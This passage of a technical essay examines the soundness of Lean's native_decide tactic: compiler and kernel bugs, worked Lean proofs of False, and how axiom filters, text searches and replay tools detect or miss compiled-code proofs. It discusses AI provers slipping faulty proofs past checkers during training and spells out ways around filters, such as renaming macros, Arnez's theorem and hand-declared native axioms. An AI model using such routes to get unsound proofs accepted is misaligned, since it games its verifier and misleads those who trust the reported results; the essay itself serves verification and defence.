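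Unlike a published theorem, a reward can sometimes be wrong, as long as better reasoning still earns more of it. Developers already train models on much noisier signals than Lean's, including judgments by human graders and other models. If native_decide wrongly accepts one proof in a million, and the errors have nothing in common, the effect on the model should be negligible. GasStationManager moved partway towards this view later in May 2025, after finding native_decide in published solutions by the Kimina prover. He was "somewhat conflicted", but thought it might be reasonable to allow the tactic from the start of training if the developers knew about its problems.

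The weak point is the assumption that errors have nothing in common. Harmonic trains Aristotle on proofs found by its own search, after filtering out trivial ones. If a faulty proof gets through, the next version of the model becomes more likely to write others like it, and those get through too. An error that is rare at the start of training can become common, so the low rate Achim reported in July 2025 is weak evidence of what would happen after much more training. GasStationManager's "constant arms race" refers to repairing each fault as it turns up. Harmonic can also repair only the faults it notices, and when a model gets a faulty proof past the checker, the training program records a success without alerting anyone.

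GasStationManager suggested planting canaries, statements known to be false, among the training problems. A variant is to include both a statement and its negation and check whether the model proves both. Rute thought this would be harder with language models than with traditional provers, since a language model may not try to prove an obviously false statement. GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model caught this way might leave developers with models that avoid the canaries. Harmonic's Aristotle can already do part of this, since its search can try to prove a goal's negation as well as the goal. The company's paper describes this as a way to abandon hopeless branches and disprove false statements. Accepted proofs of both would be strong evidence of a fault, but the search would have to run long enough to find them.

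Achim's remark about performance is harder to use in the tactic's defence, because if Harmonic can switch native_decide off and lose little, the tactic adds little to the number of problems solved. It could still be very powerful in the sense that it saves a lot of work on individual goals. A prover with native_decide will use it wherever it is the quickest way to finish, but without it may reach the same result by a longer route. This would fit Meiburg's count of the calls in the olympiad proofs. Replacing native_decide with decide would have failed for nearly all of them, so a run without native_decide would have had to find other arguments.

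On this reading, Harmonic gains mainly speed and convenience from the tactic, and its users lose a proof they can recheck themselves. "Little reduction" is therefore a reason to switch the tactic off for the proofs that Harmonic gives to users.

The answer is less clear for training, because Achim was describing runs of a system that had already learned with native_decide available. A prover that never had it might do worse, because it would have fewer early successes to learn from, or better, because it would have practised the alternatives. Achim gave no numbers for either case. If faults are as rare as he said, removing the tactic from training also brings only a small benefit. But the drawback of removing it stays roughly the same, while further training can make the faults more frequent, so his own estimate seems to support training without it.

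### What Harmonic did afterwards

Harmonic's staff seem to have kept to this policy until at least January 2026. But on 11 December 2025, Lawrence Wu of Harmonic wrote in Kudryashov's thread that people often asked the company to replace native_decide with decide, or with `decide +kernel` where decide fails. A few days later Meiburg described how users could do part of this themselves by importing a file that redefines native_decide as another name for `decide +kernel`. Aristotle can still write native_decide, but only the kernel's evaluation can close the goal, and the user then replaces the name in the finished proof. Meiburg gave no guarantees and warned that this "may very well hurt proving ability". He was also talking about a similar trick for another tactic, so his warning doesn't directly contradict Achim, but he was less confident than Achim.

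Users also complained that Aristotle called aesop, a general search tactic, in the middle of proofs, where later changes to the library could easily break them. Wu first offered a workaround of the same kind, then announced that Harmonic had changed Aristotle to stop this. No Harmonic employee in the thread announced a similar change for native_decide.

Newer versions of Lean may force developers to decide whether to accept native_decide proofs. Aristotle was running Lean 4.24.0 when it rejected the user's five axioms with a message about "unexpected axioms". In that version native_decide declared no new axiom, so a check for newly declared axioms would not have detected it. Since 4.29.0 native_decide does declare one, so a developer who uses that kind of check has to either make an explicit exception for native axioms or reject the proofs.

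### Could native evaluation become trusted?

Mirek Olšák argued in GasStationManager's thread that native_decide "should eventually become trusted", but wasn't sure how controversial this opinion was. Olšák knew of three reasons to distrust it and thought people could in principle address them all. First, the compiler is large and can have bugs, but someone could prove it correct, which would be a long project but not a completely unrealistic one. Second, users can attach their own implementations, but native_decide could record which ones it relied on, or a safe version could refuse them. Third, compiled code can lead to strange objects, such as natural numbers larger than any that one can count up to. Olšák found these weird but not contradictory, and suggested that worried users imagine them as 10¹⁰⁰.

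Olšák did all this work because he thought the kernel would never compete with fast evaluation. Böving's example of a very large SAT certificate supports this. He pointed out that a step-by-step trace of the compiled run would be as hard for the kernel to check as the certificate itself. Better kernels have not come close to closing the gap. Even con-leche's improvement on the official kernel is small compared with the several orders of magnitude Böving described.

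The obvious obstacle is the cost of verifying a compiler. Voss guessed in May 2025 that it might cost tens of millions of dollars in labour and be harder than verifying CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct with the proof assistant Rocq. GasStationManager expected AI to do much of the work. That now looks like the better guess, since AI has written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean ships with two verified kernels.

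There are obstacles besides money. Böving said that Lean's developers don't want a verified compiler, because they would have to repair its proofs whenever they changed it. AI may make that easier too. He thought adding a separate engine for native computation that people could trust was more realistic, and Olšák did not object. Carneiro also described a technical problem. Lean translates each definition twice, once into a term for the kernel and once into code for the compiler, and doesn't store the version that both came from. Anyone who later wants to prove that the two agree therefore lacks the version that connects them. Rute listed some options that would take less work, but Voss pointed out that most of them would reduce the need for native_decide rather than make it more trustworthy.

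Weiyi Wang raised a different objection. Lean's logic leaves some questions open, so it is compatible with a model in which any two types with the same number of elements are equal. Someone had found that Lean's compiler was incompatible with this model, and the developers had fixed that case. Wang asked how people would remember to look for the next incompatibility. Olšák first suggested giving up the model, then realized that the example depended on one unsafe replacement function, and answered that people should vet every function in the trusted part of the compiler. Vetting would deal with the case Wang mentioned, but it is less clear that it would catch an assumption built into the compiler itself that nobody has thought to write down.

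The argument for eventually trusting native_decide is strongest in software verification. GasStationManager wants guarantees about programs that people run, and a program proved correct in Lean still has to go through the compiler before it can run. Such a user already trusts the compiler, so they gain much less by refusing native_decide. But GasStationManager wrote in Meiburg's thread that the known exploits still made manual checking necessary. He later suggested keeping two proofs of the same result, a short, fast one with native_decide and a longer one for security.

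This argument doesn't justify accepting native_decide proofs from AI provers today, and Olšák agreed that replacing the calls made sense for now. The argument also has little to do with how those provers use the tactic. GasStationManager had mostly seen them use it for small computations, such as the base case of an induction, where speed hardly matters. One of Harmonic's calls checked that 2 divides 8 exactly three times. The kernel can't evaluate this because of how Mathlib defines the function that counts the divisions, but a short lemma about that function would prove it without compiled code.

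## Whether trusting the compiler is riskier than trusting the kernel

Anyone who accepts a native_decide proof must trust both the compiler and the kernel, which still checks the rest of the proof. So the proof can't be safer than one the kernel has checked in full. It could be nearly as safe if compiler faults are rare and hard to reach, or if the kernel has so many faults that the compiler's add little risk. The second possibility would have sounded odd before the summer of 2026, when people working with AI models found several ways to get a proof of False past the kernel.

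Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, asked Lean users how they could prove `False` with `native_decide`. Some of their methods require whoever writes the proof to add faulty code. Others use only functions already in Lean, so a rule against new definitions or attributes would not stop them.

### A definition with a wrong override

A definition that is easy to reason about is often slow to run, so programmers use implemented_by to give the compiler a faster one. Lean checks only that the two functions have the same type. Hanson (2026), in *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, posted about a minimal case, a constant equal to true whose override was also true. In the following example the override is wrong:

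```lean
def square (n : Nat) : Nat := n * n

@[implemented_by square]
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem by_logic : double 3 = 6 := by decide
theorem by_code  : double 3 = 9 := by native_decide
```

In Lean's logic, `double 3` means 3 + 3. The kernel unfolds the definition, gets 6 and accepts the first theorem, `double 3 = 6`. The compiler follows the attribute instead and generates a call to `square 3`, which returns 9. native_decide then compares 9 with 9, gets true, and adds an axiom stating that `double 3 = 9` evaluates to true. The two theorems together give 6 = 9, a contradiction.

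Testing the function only on 0 and 2 would miss the fault, because doubling and squaring give the same results for those inputs. The native axiom reveals the fault in this case, since anyone can see that twice 3 isn't 9. It would help much less if the function took a page to define.

Rute thought in July 2025 that wrong overrides were the most likely way for this to happen in practice, and said Lean's developers already fixed each one as soon as someone found it. That is reassuring about the overrides in Lean's own libraries, which many people use. It doesn't cover an override in the same file as the proof, because the first person to look at that override may be the one who has to judge the proof.

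### Foreign code and compiler rewrites

The extern attribute tells the compiler to call a function written in another language, usually C. Lean's library uses it for many operations on numbers, strings and arrays. It has the same weakness as implemented_by, because the computer runs a different function from the one in the logic, and only the programmers' care keeps the two in agreement. Robin Arnez put both attributes in the same class in Rute's thread.

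A fault of this kind needs no new attribute if Lean already contains a mismatch between a function's definition and its compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security firm used Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string to get Lean 4.33.1 to accept a very short "proof" of the theorem. If a program requests one byte at an extremely large position, the function's definition in the logic returns the empty string, because the position is past the end of the original string. The compiled version returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, native_decide proved that it wasn't, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

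The firm found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, but the compiled function still differed from its definition until a second fix five days after the report. A function can be safe to run and work correctly in every program that uses it, yet differ from its definition on inputs that no sensible program supplies. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a difference because ordinary users don't care about it.

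All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had this fault, and the release candidate for 4.34.0 was the first to fix it. Developers of benchmarks and training systems often stay on one version of Lean to keep their results comparable, so they are left with that version's mismatches even after later versions fix them.

The third attribute, csimp, requires a proof that the two functions are equal, but Carneiro showed in May 2025 that this requirement wasn't enough to make it safe. He used a supposed proof that Lean had exempted from its usual rules to make the compiler run true in place of a constant that the logic defined as false. He also limited the replacement to a few lines, so later commands to inspect the definitions showed nothing unusual. When an honest programmer uses csimp with an ordinary proof, the replacement is about as trustworthy as any other theorem in the library. The weakness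 is that the compiler acts on the attribute, but Lean.ofReduceBool did not record what kind of proof had justified it.

### An open-ended set of extensions

Like Voss, Carneiro objected that accepting Lean.ofReduceBool means trusting every extension anyone attaches to the compiler. An axiom such as propext has one fixed statement, so logicians could study it once. Lean.ofReduceBool also had a fixed statement, but what it let people prove depended on attributes elsewhere, so a project could add an override that made the axiom prove things it couldn't prove before. Carneiro called the axiom "pretty much useless from a trust perspective" except for checking that a proof doesn't use it.

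Henrik Böving disagreed about bv_decide. He said that only overrides in Lean's core library can affect that tactic, and that people can review those, so the set isn't open-ended. Carneiro replied that someone who sees only Lean.ofReduceBool in a list of axioms can't tell whether bv_decide or something else put it there, and suggested a separate axiom for bv_decide. Böving objected that anyone could use that axiom, and Carneiro agreed that the axiom would help with tracking but wouldn't protect against an adversary.

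I think Böving and Carneiro were both right, but about different readers. Someone who has written `bv_decide` in their own file knows which code ran and can use Böving's argument. A reader who receives a finished proof must also trust the process that produced it, which in Carneiro's words "implicates the entire elaborator and all the rest of lean". The native axioms used since version 4.29.0 settle part of the dispute. Each covers a single expression, and a later override can't change what an existing axiom states. But the evidence for each axiom is still a run that could have used any extension in force at the time.

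Böving also said that the overrides in core were among the best-tested code Lean has and were probably fine. The string function that Trail of Bits found to be faulty sixteen months later was in core. This suggests that reviewing the core overrides is harder than Böving implied, because the reviewer has to think of inputs that no caller would use. It doesn't show that bv_decide is unsound, since nothing suggests that its certificate checker ever reads a byte at a position that triggers the fault.

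### Functions that read the outside world

In Lean's logic, a function always returns the same result for the same arguments, but reading a clock or drawing a random number can give a different result each time. Lean therefore has each input-output function take an extra argument, which stands for the current state of the world, and return a new state along with its result. Two clock readings can then differ because the state has changed in between.

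The problem was that, until at least May 2025, Lean defined IO.RealWorld, the type of world states, as another name for a type with exactly one element. In the logic, the world therefore never changed, and two readings of the same counter had to be equal. But a running program could read the counter twice and get two different numbers. native_decide could then prove that the readings differed, even though the kernel accepted a proof that they were equal.

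Carneiro had found a version of this using random bytes by October 2023, though by his account it failed a quarter of the time. In Rute's thread, Arnez replaced the random bytes with the counter Lean uses to measure how much work it has done, which made the result much more reliable. Rute then fitted it into a single tactic proof and called it the most interesting case so far. The proof needed no new axiom or override and used only the usual tactics, so a prover that is only allowed to fill in tactic proofs could in principle write it.

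The obvious repair is to make IO.RealWorld opaque, so that the logic contains the type but no information about how many elements it has. A comment in Lean's source code already listed this as something to do, and Kim Morrison had proposed it in 2023 in the Zulip Chat Archive's discussion of the random bytes. Eric Wieser thought it would be enough to stop Arnez's example. The example has to start from a particular state of the world, and nobody could write one down if the type were opaque. Leaving the state as a variable doesn't work either, because native_decide doesn't accept expressions with free variables.

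Niels Voss worried about something deeper in a December 2024 thread of the Zulip Chat Archive. A program can keep an old state of the world and use it a second time, as though the intervening events had not happened. Kyle Miller answered that affine types, whose values a program may use at most once, could prevent this, but Lean doesn't have them. (The alternative, Miller joked, was to invent time travel.)

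At the end of July 2025 Rute reported that the example with the counter seemed to have stopped working. Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at inlining, which replaces a function call with the function's code, and that his own version still worked. Rute soon had a new version too. Cameron Zwarich, who was working on the compiler, thanked them for the test cases and hoped to merge a fix, pull request 9631, within about a week. The fix would also make the axiom list for Carneiro's 2023 example always include sorryAx. The next day Parth Shastri pointed out that ST, Lean's type for computations with local mutable state, was also a problem, so the fix might not resolve every mismatch of this kind.

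Zwarich wanted a plan to fix every known bug in native_decide, starting with those likely to come up in reinforcement learning on Mathlib. Bugs that only a deliberate attacker would exploit could wait. This order is sensible if AI provers mostly find faults by accident. It also means the tactic may become fairly safe for ordinary training problems long before it is safe against someone trying to cheat.

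### Faults in the compiler and its runtime

Arnez suggested defining a compiler bug as anything that lets native_decide prove False under otherwise sound conditions. This standard is stricter than that of most programmers, who would be content with a compiler that handled every program they actually wrote.

Besides the compiler, the standard has to cover the runtime, the C and C++ code that manages memory, numbers and files while a Lean program runs. *who watches the watchers*, a blog post on kirancodes.me (April 2026), reports an overflow in the runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month. A request to read an impossibly large number of bytes from a file made the runtime reserve a buffer of only 23 bytes and then write past the end of it. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug shows what kind of code is in the trusted base and how long an error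 can stay there, though it isn't an example of a false theorem, since a proof about prime numbers has no reason to open a ZIP file.

Compiled code can also go wrong because a proof was wrong. The compiler drops proofs but relies on what they established, such as that a division leaves no remainder. Arnez gave an example in which a false theorem served as the proof that 2 divides −1. The quotient was then −1 in Lean's logic, but the compiled routine returned 0. He added that this hardly counts, since anyone who has a false theorem doesn't need native_decide to prove something false. Still, an error in the kernel would here cause a second error in the compiled code.

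Running compiled code can establish facts that Lean's logic can neither prove nor refute. Lean accepts a function that might never finish if the programmer marks it as partial. The logic then treats the function as an unknown value of the right type, while the compiled function returns definite answers that native_decide can turn into theorems. In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mirek Olšák and others tried to work out a logical rule for what such runs can prove, and Olšák found examples with delayed evaluation that one candidate rule did not cover. Theorems proved this way need not contradict anything, but they describe what the program does when it runs, and a mathematician could not derive them from the function's definition in the logic.

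### The kernel's own record

The kernel's shortcut for whole-number arithmetic resembles native evaluation, and it has also caused bugs. In May 2025, in Rute's thread, Bhavik Mehta posted a proof of False that used `decide +kernel` and no compiled code from the user. The kernel's shortcut for powers had not checked that the base was a numeral before calculating with it, which pull request 8060 fixed. In January 2026, according to a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, someone sent the kernel a malformed number and got a false theorem past two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify.

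The library itself, GMP, has had bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), warn that GMP versions before 6.3.0 can give wrong results in rare cases, and that Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer. To keep its arithmetic within a well-tested range, the kernel also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

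Other parts of the kernel got much more attention in the summer of 2026. On 22 July the developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. People who used comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, were safe from the bug.

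They were not safe from the next one. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The developers had a fix ready an hour after that.

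de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the fault to nested inductive types. These are user-defined data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a type into a simpler auxiliary one. If the type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared during the translation and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could put an expression there that made no sense and go on to derive False.

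Lean's normal front end would have caught the bad expression, so an author has to bypass it with metaprogramming, which is Lean code that builds definitions and hands them directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, but de Moura thought this was misguided because an attacker could also write the stored proof files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad input whatever its source. native_decide doesn't keep the checker separate from the proof's author, who may have written part of the code whose answer Lean accepts.

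Kumar's proof also got past the week-old version of nanoda because of a second, unrelated bug. The proof contained an expression that the official kernel never checked and that the old nanoda checked but wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and its developer had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

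By August several people, including Daniel Selsam, were looking for kernel bugs on purpose. Five of the faults that came out of that summer affected the official kernel in quite different ways:

| Issue or pull request | Release with the fix | What went wrong | Other kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14576 | 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel didn't check an unused type parameter | Current nanoda rejects the fault; lean4lean shared it |
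| 14613 | 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognize some types as propositions | nanoda caught it |
| 14806 | 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel chained earlier equality tests together, so the order of the tests changed the result | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 14807 | 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel took a malformed term for an ordinary non-proposition | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably did not have the bug |
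| 14838 | 4.33.1, 21 August | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | No effect on nanoda |

The last of these needed a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. It is also a fault in the runtime, which the official kernel shares with compiled Lean programs. The two trusted bases overlap here, as they do in GMP, so someone who avoids native_decide but checks proofs only with the official kernel still depends on some of the code they were trying to avoid.

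Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the Collatz affair as a reason to doubt the design of systems like Lean. He argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that they put too much in the kernel. Isabelle is designed to work without stored proof terms, and Paulson compared keeping them for independent checking to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

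Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further bugs Selsam had found. This weakens Paulson's point but doesn't quite answer it, because Selsam was looking for bugs, and the result only shows that nanoda would have caught a proof that exploited one of them. Bug 14807 is better evidence for Paulson, since one false proof passed both kernels. People who write separate programs for the same complicated rules can make the same mistake. They can also copy one, as happened with bug 14576, which lean4lean had because its author ported the affected code from the official kernel.

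### Kernels that come with a proof

Breitner responded to the bugs by trying to build a kernel that could not have them. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he first asked Claude at the end of July for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The kernel that eventually resulted, Con-leche, instead has a single proof about the whole program. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

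The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets Lean's types as sets so that all the accepted theorems are true, which means con-leche can't accept a proof of False. De Moura mentions two assumptions behind this, that the set theory is consistent and that the official kernel was right when it checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel would matter only if that particular proof happened to use it, so the second assumption is less circular than it sounds.

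The computer also has to run con-leche correctly. Lean's compiler compiles con-leche, which is itself a Lean program, so a compiler bug could make it accept a proof that the verified algorithm would reject. People who refuse native_decide because of the compiler therefore still rely on the compiler when they use con-leche, but for much less. Con-leche is one fixed program that treats a submitted proof as data, and the proof's author can't attach an override to con-leche.

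To reduce even this dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, then used a tool named Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share a bug, so if both programs accept a proof, a compiler bug is probably not the reason. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to finish within months, which would give Lean a third verified kernel.

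Since version 4.35.0 of October 2026, users can run these checks with the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, using a stripped-down program that contains the official kernel. The `--paranoid` option also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the normal version might continue and return a wrong answer. De Moura concedes that this export method does not yet scale to the largest AI-written projects, which run to tens of millions of lines. However, the Lean community used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

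### Why more kernels do not test a native axiom

This protection does not extend to a native computation, because every kernel accepts axioms without proof. An exported copy of the theorem `double 3 = 9` contains the definition of `double` as n + n and the false native axiom. If the user has permitted the axiom, each kernel accepts the theorem, although any of them could compute in a few steps that `double 3` is 6.

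One could build a checker that evaluates native axioms, but it would repeat the work of `decide +kernel` and fail on exactly the computations that are too slow or too awkward for the kernel.

Con-leche's guarantee doesn't help either. No model can make 6 equal to 9, so the theorem about con-leche can't hold if con-leche accepts a project with a false axiom. Either con-leche rejects the axiom, or its guarantee holds only if the axiom is true, and the user still has to ask whether the compiled code ran correctly.

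The main reason to think the compiler is riskier than the kernel is that rechecking a proof with more kernels won't expose a compiler error. This has little to do with how many bugs each has had. For a false theorem that rests only on the standard axioms to pass every kernel a careful reader runs, each kernel must have a bug, and one proof must trigger them all. Kumar's file got past two kernels this way, one of them out of date. A false native_decide proof needs only a single mismatch in any function that the computation reaches.

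The bug count from the summer of 2026 is weak evidence that the kernel is riskier than the compiler. People reported more faults in the kernel than in native evaluation, but they were searching the kernel hard, since a proof of a false theorem there is newsworthy. Hardly anyone had a motive to search native evaluation, which Lean's developers had never asked people to trust to the same degree. Trail of Bits came across the string bug while trying out a method of code review, and said that it was not a kernel soundness bug.

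The faults also differ in how a prover would reach them. According to de Moura, only metaprograms can exploit bug 14576 and the others that Selsam had found by 1 August, so a model limited to ordinary theorems and tactics cannot reach them. Mehta's example with powers, from a year earlier, is an exception. Arnez's counter and the string function involved only ordinary definitions and tactics. A developer can block the kernel bugs that need metaprograms by forbidding metaprogramming in submitted proofs, and would lose little by doing so, but a model can exploit mismatches in the library for as long as native_decide is allowed.

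For an honest author with a small computation, the added risk still seems tiny. Checking that 8 can be divided by 2 three times won't trigger the string bug, and an honest author has no reason to write a proof that reads Lean's work counter. Such an author is probably more likely to state the wrong theorem than to run into either problem. This estimate doesn't apply to a prover in training, which may try unusual inputs that no programmer would think of.

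Deliberate exploitation has so far been a mostly hypothetical danger. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. De Moura was more worried about the kernels. Openwall's security notice on bug 14576 (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is going to keep happening." With a kernel bug, at least, the developers can add the false proof to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public set of tests, and run it against all 36 checkers there.

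## Whether checks can reliably detect a native_decide proof

People who reject proofs that depend on compiled code need a way to detect them. So do people who accept such proofs as theorems with an assumption, because they have to tell readers what the assumption is.

Lean's ordinary signs of success don't show whether a proof uses native_decide. In the editor, a blue double tick appears next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, whatever axioms the file and its imports declare. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the tick appears even if the proof cites an earlier theorem that contains a sorry, and building the project without errors or warnings gives the same guarantee as the tick. A native axiom doesn't cause an error or prevent the tick from appearing, so finding one takes a separate check.

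### Searching the text

The simplest check searches the source file for "native_decide". It is almost instant and doesn't require Lean, so a developer can run it before compiling anything. It catches the tactic when an honest author has typed its name.

A text search for `native_decide` misses proofs that reach compiled code some other way. A developer can add `decide +native` and `bv_decide` to the search, but authors can define a macro that gives the tactic a new name, or cite a lemma proved with it in another file. Before Lean 4.35.0, they could also write the proof term by hand with `Lean.ofReduceBool` and use no tactic.

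A text search also rejects good proofs. If a user of Harmonic's prover has redefined native_decide as `decide +kernel`, the proof contains the forbidden word even though the kernel has checked everything. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics, with exact gas and no added axioms* (Baek, 2026) describes a 725,186-line Lean library of proofs about programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In one file, bv_decide closes three goals without adding an axiom, presumably because its simplification steps finished them before it needed the SAT solver. A search for bv_decide would flag this file even though it doesn't depend on compiled code.

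### The 2023 proof that left no trace

An axiom check avoids the problem of spelling because it looks at which axioms the finished theorem depends on. But it works only if every run of compiled code adds an axiom to the theorem's dependencies, and until October 2023 some runs didn't.

That month, Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, posted a proof of False for which `#print axioms` reported no axioms at all. It used a function, here called coin, that draws a random byte and returns true if the byte is at least 128. In outline, the proof rested on two lemmas:

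```lean
theorem first_run  : Lean.reduceBool coin = false := rfl
theorem second_run : Lean.reduceBool coin = true  := rfl
```

Each `rfl` makes the kernel check the equation by computing. Because of its special rule for `Lean.reduceBool`, the kernel ran the compiled coin both times, with a new random byte each time. If the first run returned false and the second returned true, Lean accepted both lemmas, and `false = true` followed. This happens one time in four, so Carneiro told readers to rerun the file until it worked.

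Lean.ofReduceBool didn't appear in the `#print axioms` output because Carneiro's proof of False skipped the last step of a normal native_decide proof. That step applies the axiom to turn a fact about `Lean.reduceBool aux` into a fact about `aux`. Carneiro didn't need it because his two lemmas already contradict each other as facts about `Lean.reduceBool coin`. Lean.reduceBool didn't appear either, because it was an opaque constant (a definition that the logic can't unfold) and `#print axioms` lists only axioms. Even a check that allowed only the three standard axioms would have accepted the proof.

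Carneiro suggested making Lean.reduceBool an axiom. Kim Morrison answered that this wouldn't quite work, because Lean has to be able to compute with it. Morrison's fix, pull request 2654, added a new axiom, Lean.trustCompiler, and made Lean.reduceBool and Lean.reduceNat depend on it, so that any use of them shows up in the list of axioms a proof depends on. In the first version this axiom stated False. A few hours later Carneiro reported that "the robots", presumably meaning automatic proof search, had discovered how effective it was, and asked for a true axiom instead. Morrison changed the statement to True, which adds nothing to what Lean can prove but still appears in the list. The fix came out in version 4.2.0-rc2.

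Carneiro pointed out that the fix only made his example show an extra axiom, and that the example still proved False. By his definition, a proof of False is a soundness bug if it uses only the kernel and the standard axioms, so the extra axiom meant that the example no longer counted as one.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted axioms

As the test theorem in Breitner's announcement showed, the axiom list for the same proof changed in Lean 4.29.0, when a native axiom took the place of Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler. A program that reads such a list can reject certain names or accept only certain names. The change in 4.29.0 affects the two approaches very differently. For an ordinary native_decide proof, the results are:

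| Rule | Before 4.29.0 | Since 4.29.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject sorryAx | Accepts the proof | Accepts the proof |
| Reject sorryAx and Lean.ofReduceBool | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Reject sorryAx, Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Reject any name that contains "_native" | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Accept only the three standard axioms | Rejects it | Rejects it |

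If a developer wrote a filter for Lean.ofReduceBool in 2025 and then upgraded Lean, the filter would still run without an error but would find nothing. Gonzalgo's search of Mathlib for the two old names is a documented example of such a filter. Adding the new axioms to the list by name doesn't work either, because each name includes the name of the theorem. The filter has to look for the "_native" part. In versions 4.29.0 to 4.34.1 it also has to look for the old names, because users could still call the old machinery directly.

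Provers could bypass the filter for Lean.ofReduceBool even before the change. In Hanson's thread of January 2026, Robin Arnez proved the statement of that axiom as a theorem. He had the kernel run one constant defined as true and another defined as false, which showed that Lean.reduceBool returns true for true and false for false. A Boolean has no other values, so Lean.reduceBool a = a for every a, which is equivalent to the axiom. `#print axioms` lists only Lean.trustCompiler for Arnez's theorem, so a prover that used the theorem in place of the axiom could run compiled code and still pass the filter.

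This also makes it risky to copy the list of permitted axioms from Mathlib's daily nanoda check. That list permits `Lean.trustCompiler`, which is harmless with nanoda. But on an older version of Lean, where the official kernel can run compiled code, a `#print axioms` check with the same list would accept a proof built on Arnez's theorem.

An allowlist of the standard axioms avoids these problems because nobody has to predict what the next axiom will be called. A rule that accepts native_decide with disclosure is harder to write. It could permit every axiom with "_native" in its name, but the name doesn't prove that any code ran. An author could presumably declare an axiom by hand with a name of the right form, stating that `decide (2 + 2 = 5)` equals true. Under the old system, the kernel ran the code whenever it checked the proof, so an author couldn't just assert the result. A checker that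 accepts these axioms now has to compile and run the expression in each one again, or trust whoever built the file.

`#print axioms` just prints a list, so a script that checks only whether Lean exited normally will accept any list. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, on a website that an AI model writes, describes this happening with Classical.choice. After an upgrade to Lean 4.36.0, the command listed that axiom for eight of the site's theorems, under headings that ruled it out, and still exited normally. The cause was harmless, since Lean had started using a different library proof of the same fact. Authors can guard against such surprises with `#guard_msgs`, as Arnez did for his theorem. It raises an error if a command's output isn't what they expected. But a dishonest author can change what a command in their own file prints, so a reader has to run the check from outside the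 file.

### Replaying the proof

When Lean builds a project, it stores the definitions and proofs in .olean files. lean4checker reads these files and sends every declaration through the kernel again. This catches a tactic that added a theorem without having the kernel check it. Lean has included the tool as leanchecker since version 4.28.0, and its developers have archived the separate lean4checker project.

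Replay used to reject native_decide proofs, but only by accident. lean4checker failed on Carneiro's 2023 proof with an error about an unknown declaration, because it rebuilds definitions without their compiled code, so the kernel had nothing to run. Timo Carlin-Burns found that it gave the same error for a function that always returns true. Morrison thought people wanted the tool to reject such proofs, but Carneiro thought it should accept them, with the dependence on the compiler shown as an axiom.

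Since 4.29.0 the kernel no longer has to run any code for these proofs, so replay should accept them. A project that relied on replay to exclude native_decide lost that protection when it upgraded, as did projects that filtered for Lean.ofReduceBool. Carneiro warned in 2023 that lean4checker doesn't report which axioms a proof uses, so a proof with a bad axiom can pass. Baek avoided this problem by running leanchecker over 1,506 modules and checking the axioms separately.

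Replay also can't expose a bug in the official kernel, because it uses that kernel again. It assumes that the .olean files have a valid structure, and Lean's developers warn that an attacker could craft files that don't.

In May 2025, after the trouble with DeepSeek's prover, Wieser (2025) asked in *Checking axioms with leanchecker* for an option to forbid every axiom except the standard ones. GasStationManager replied that he had already written such a tool, SafeVerify. It is based on lean4checker and also stops with an error if a proof uses a nonstandard axiom. It should therefore reject native_decide proofs from every version of Lean, as long as the list of axioms it works from is complete.

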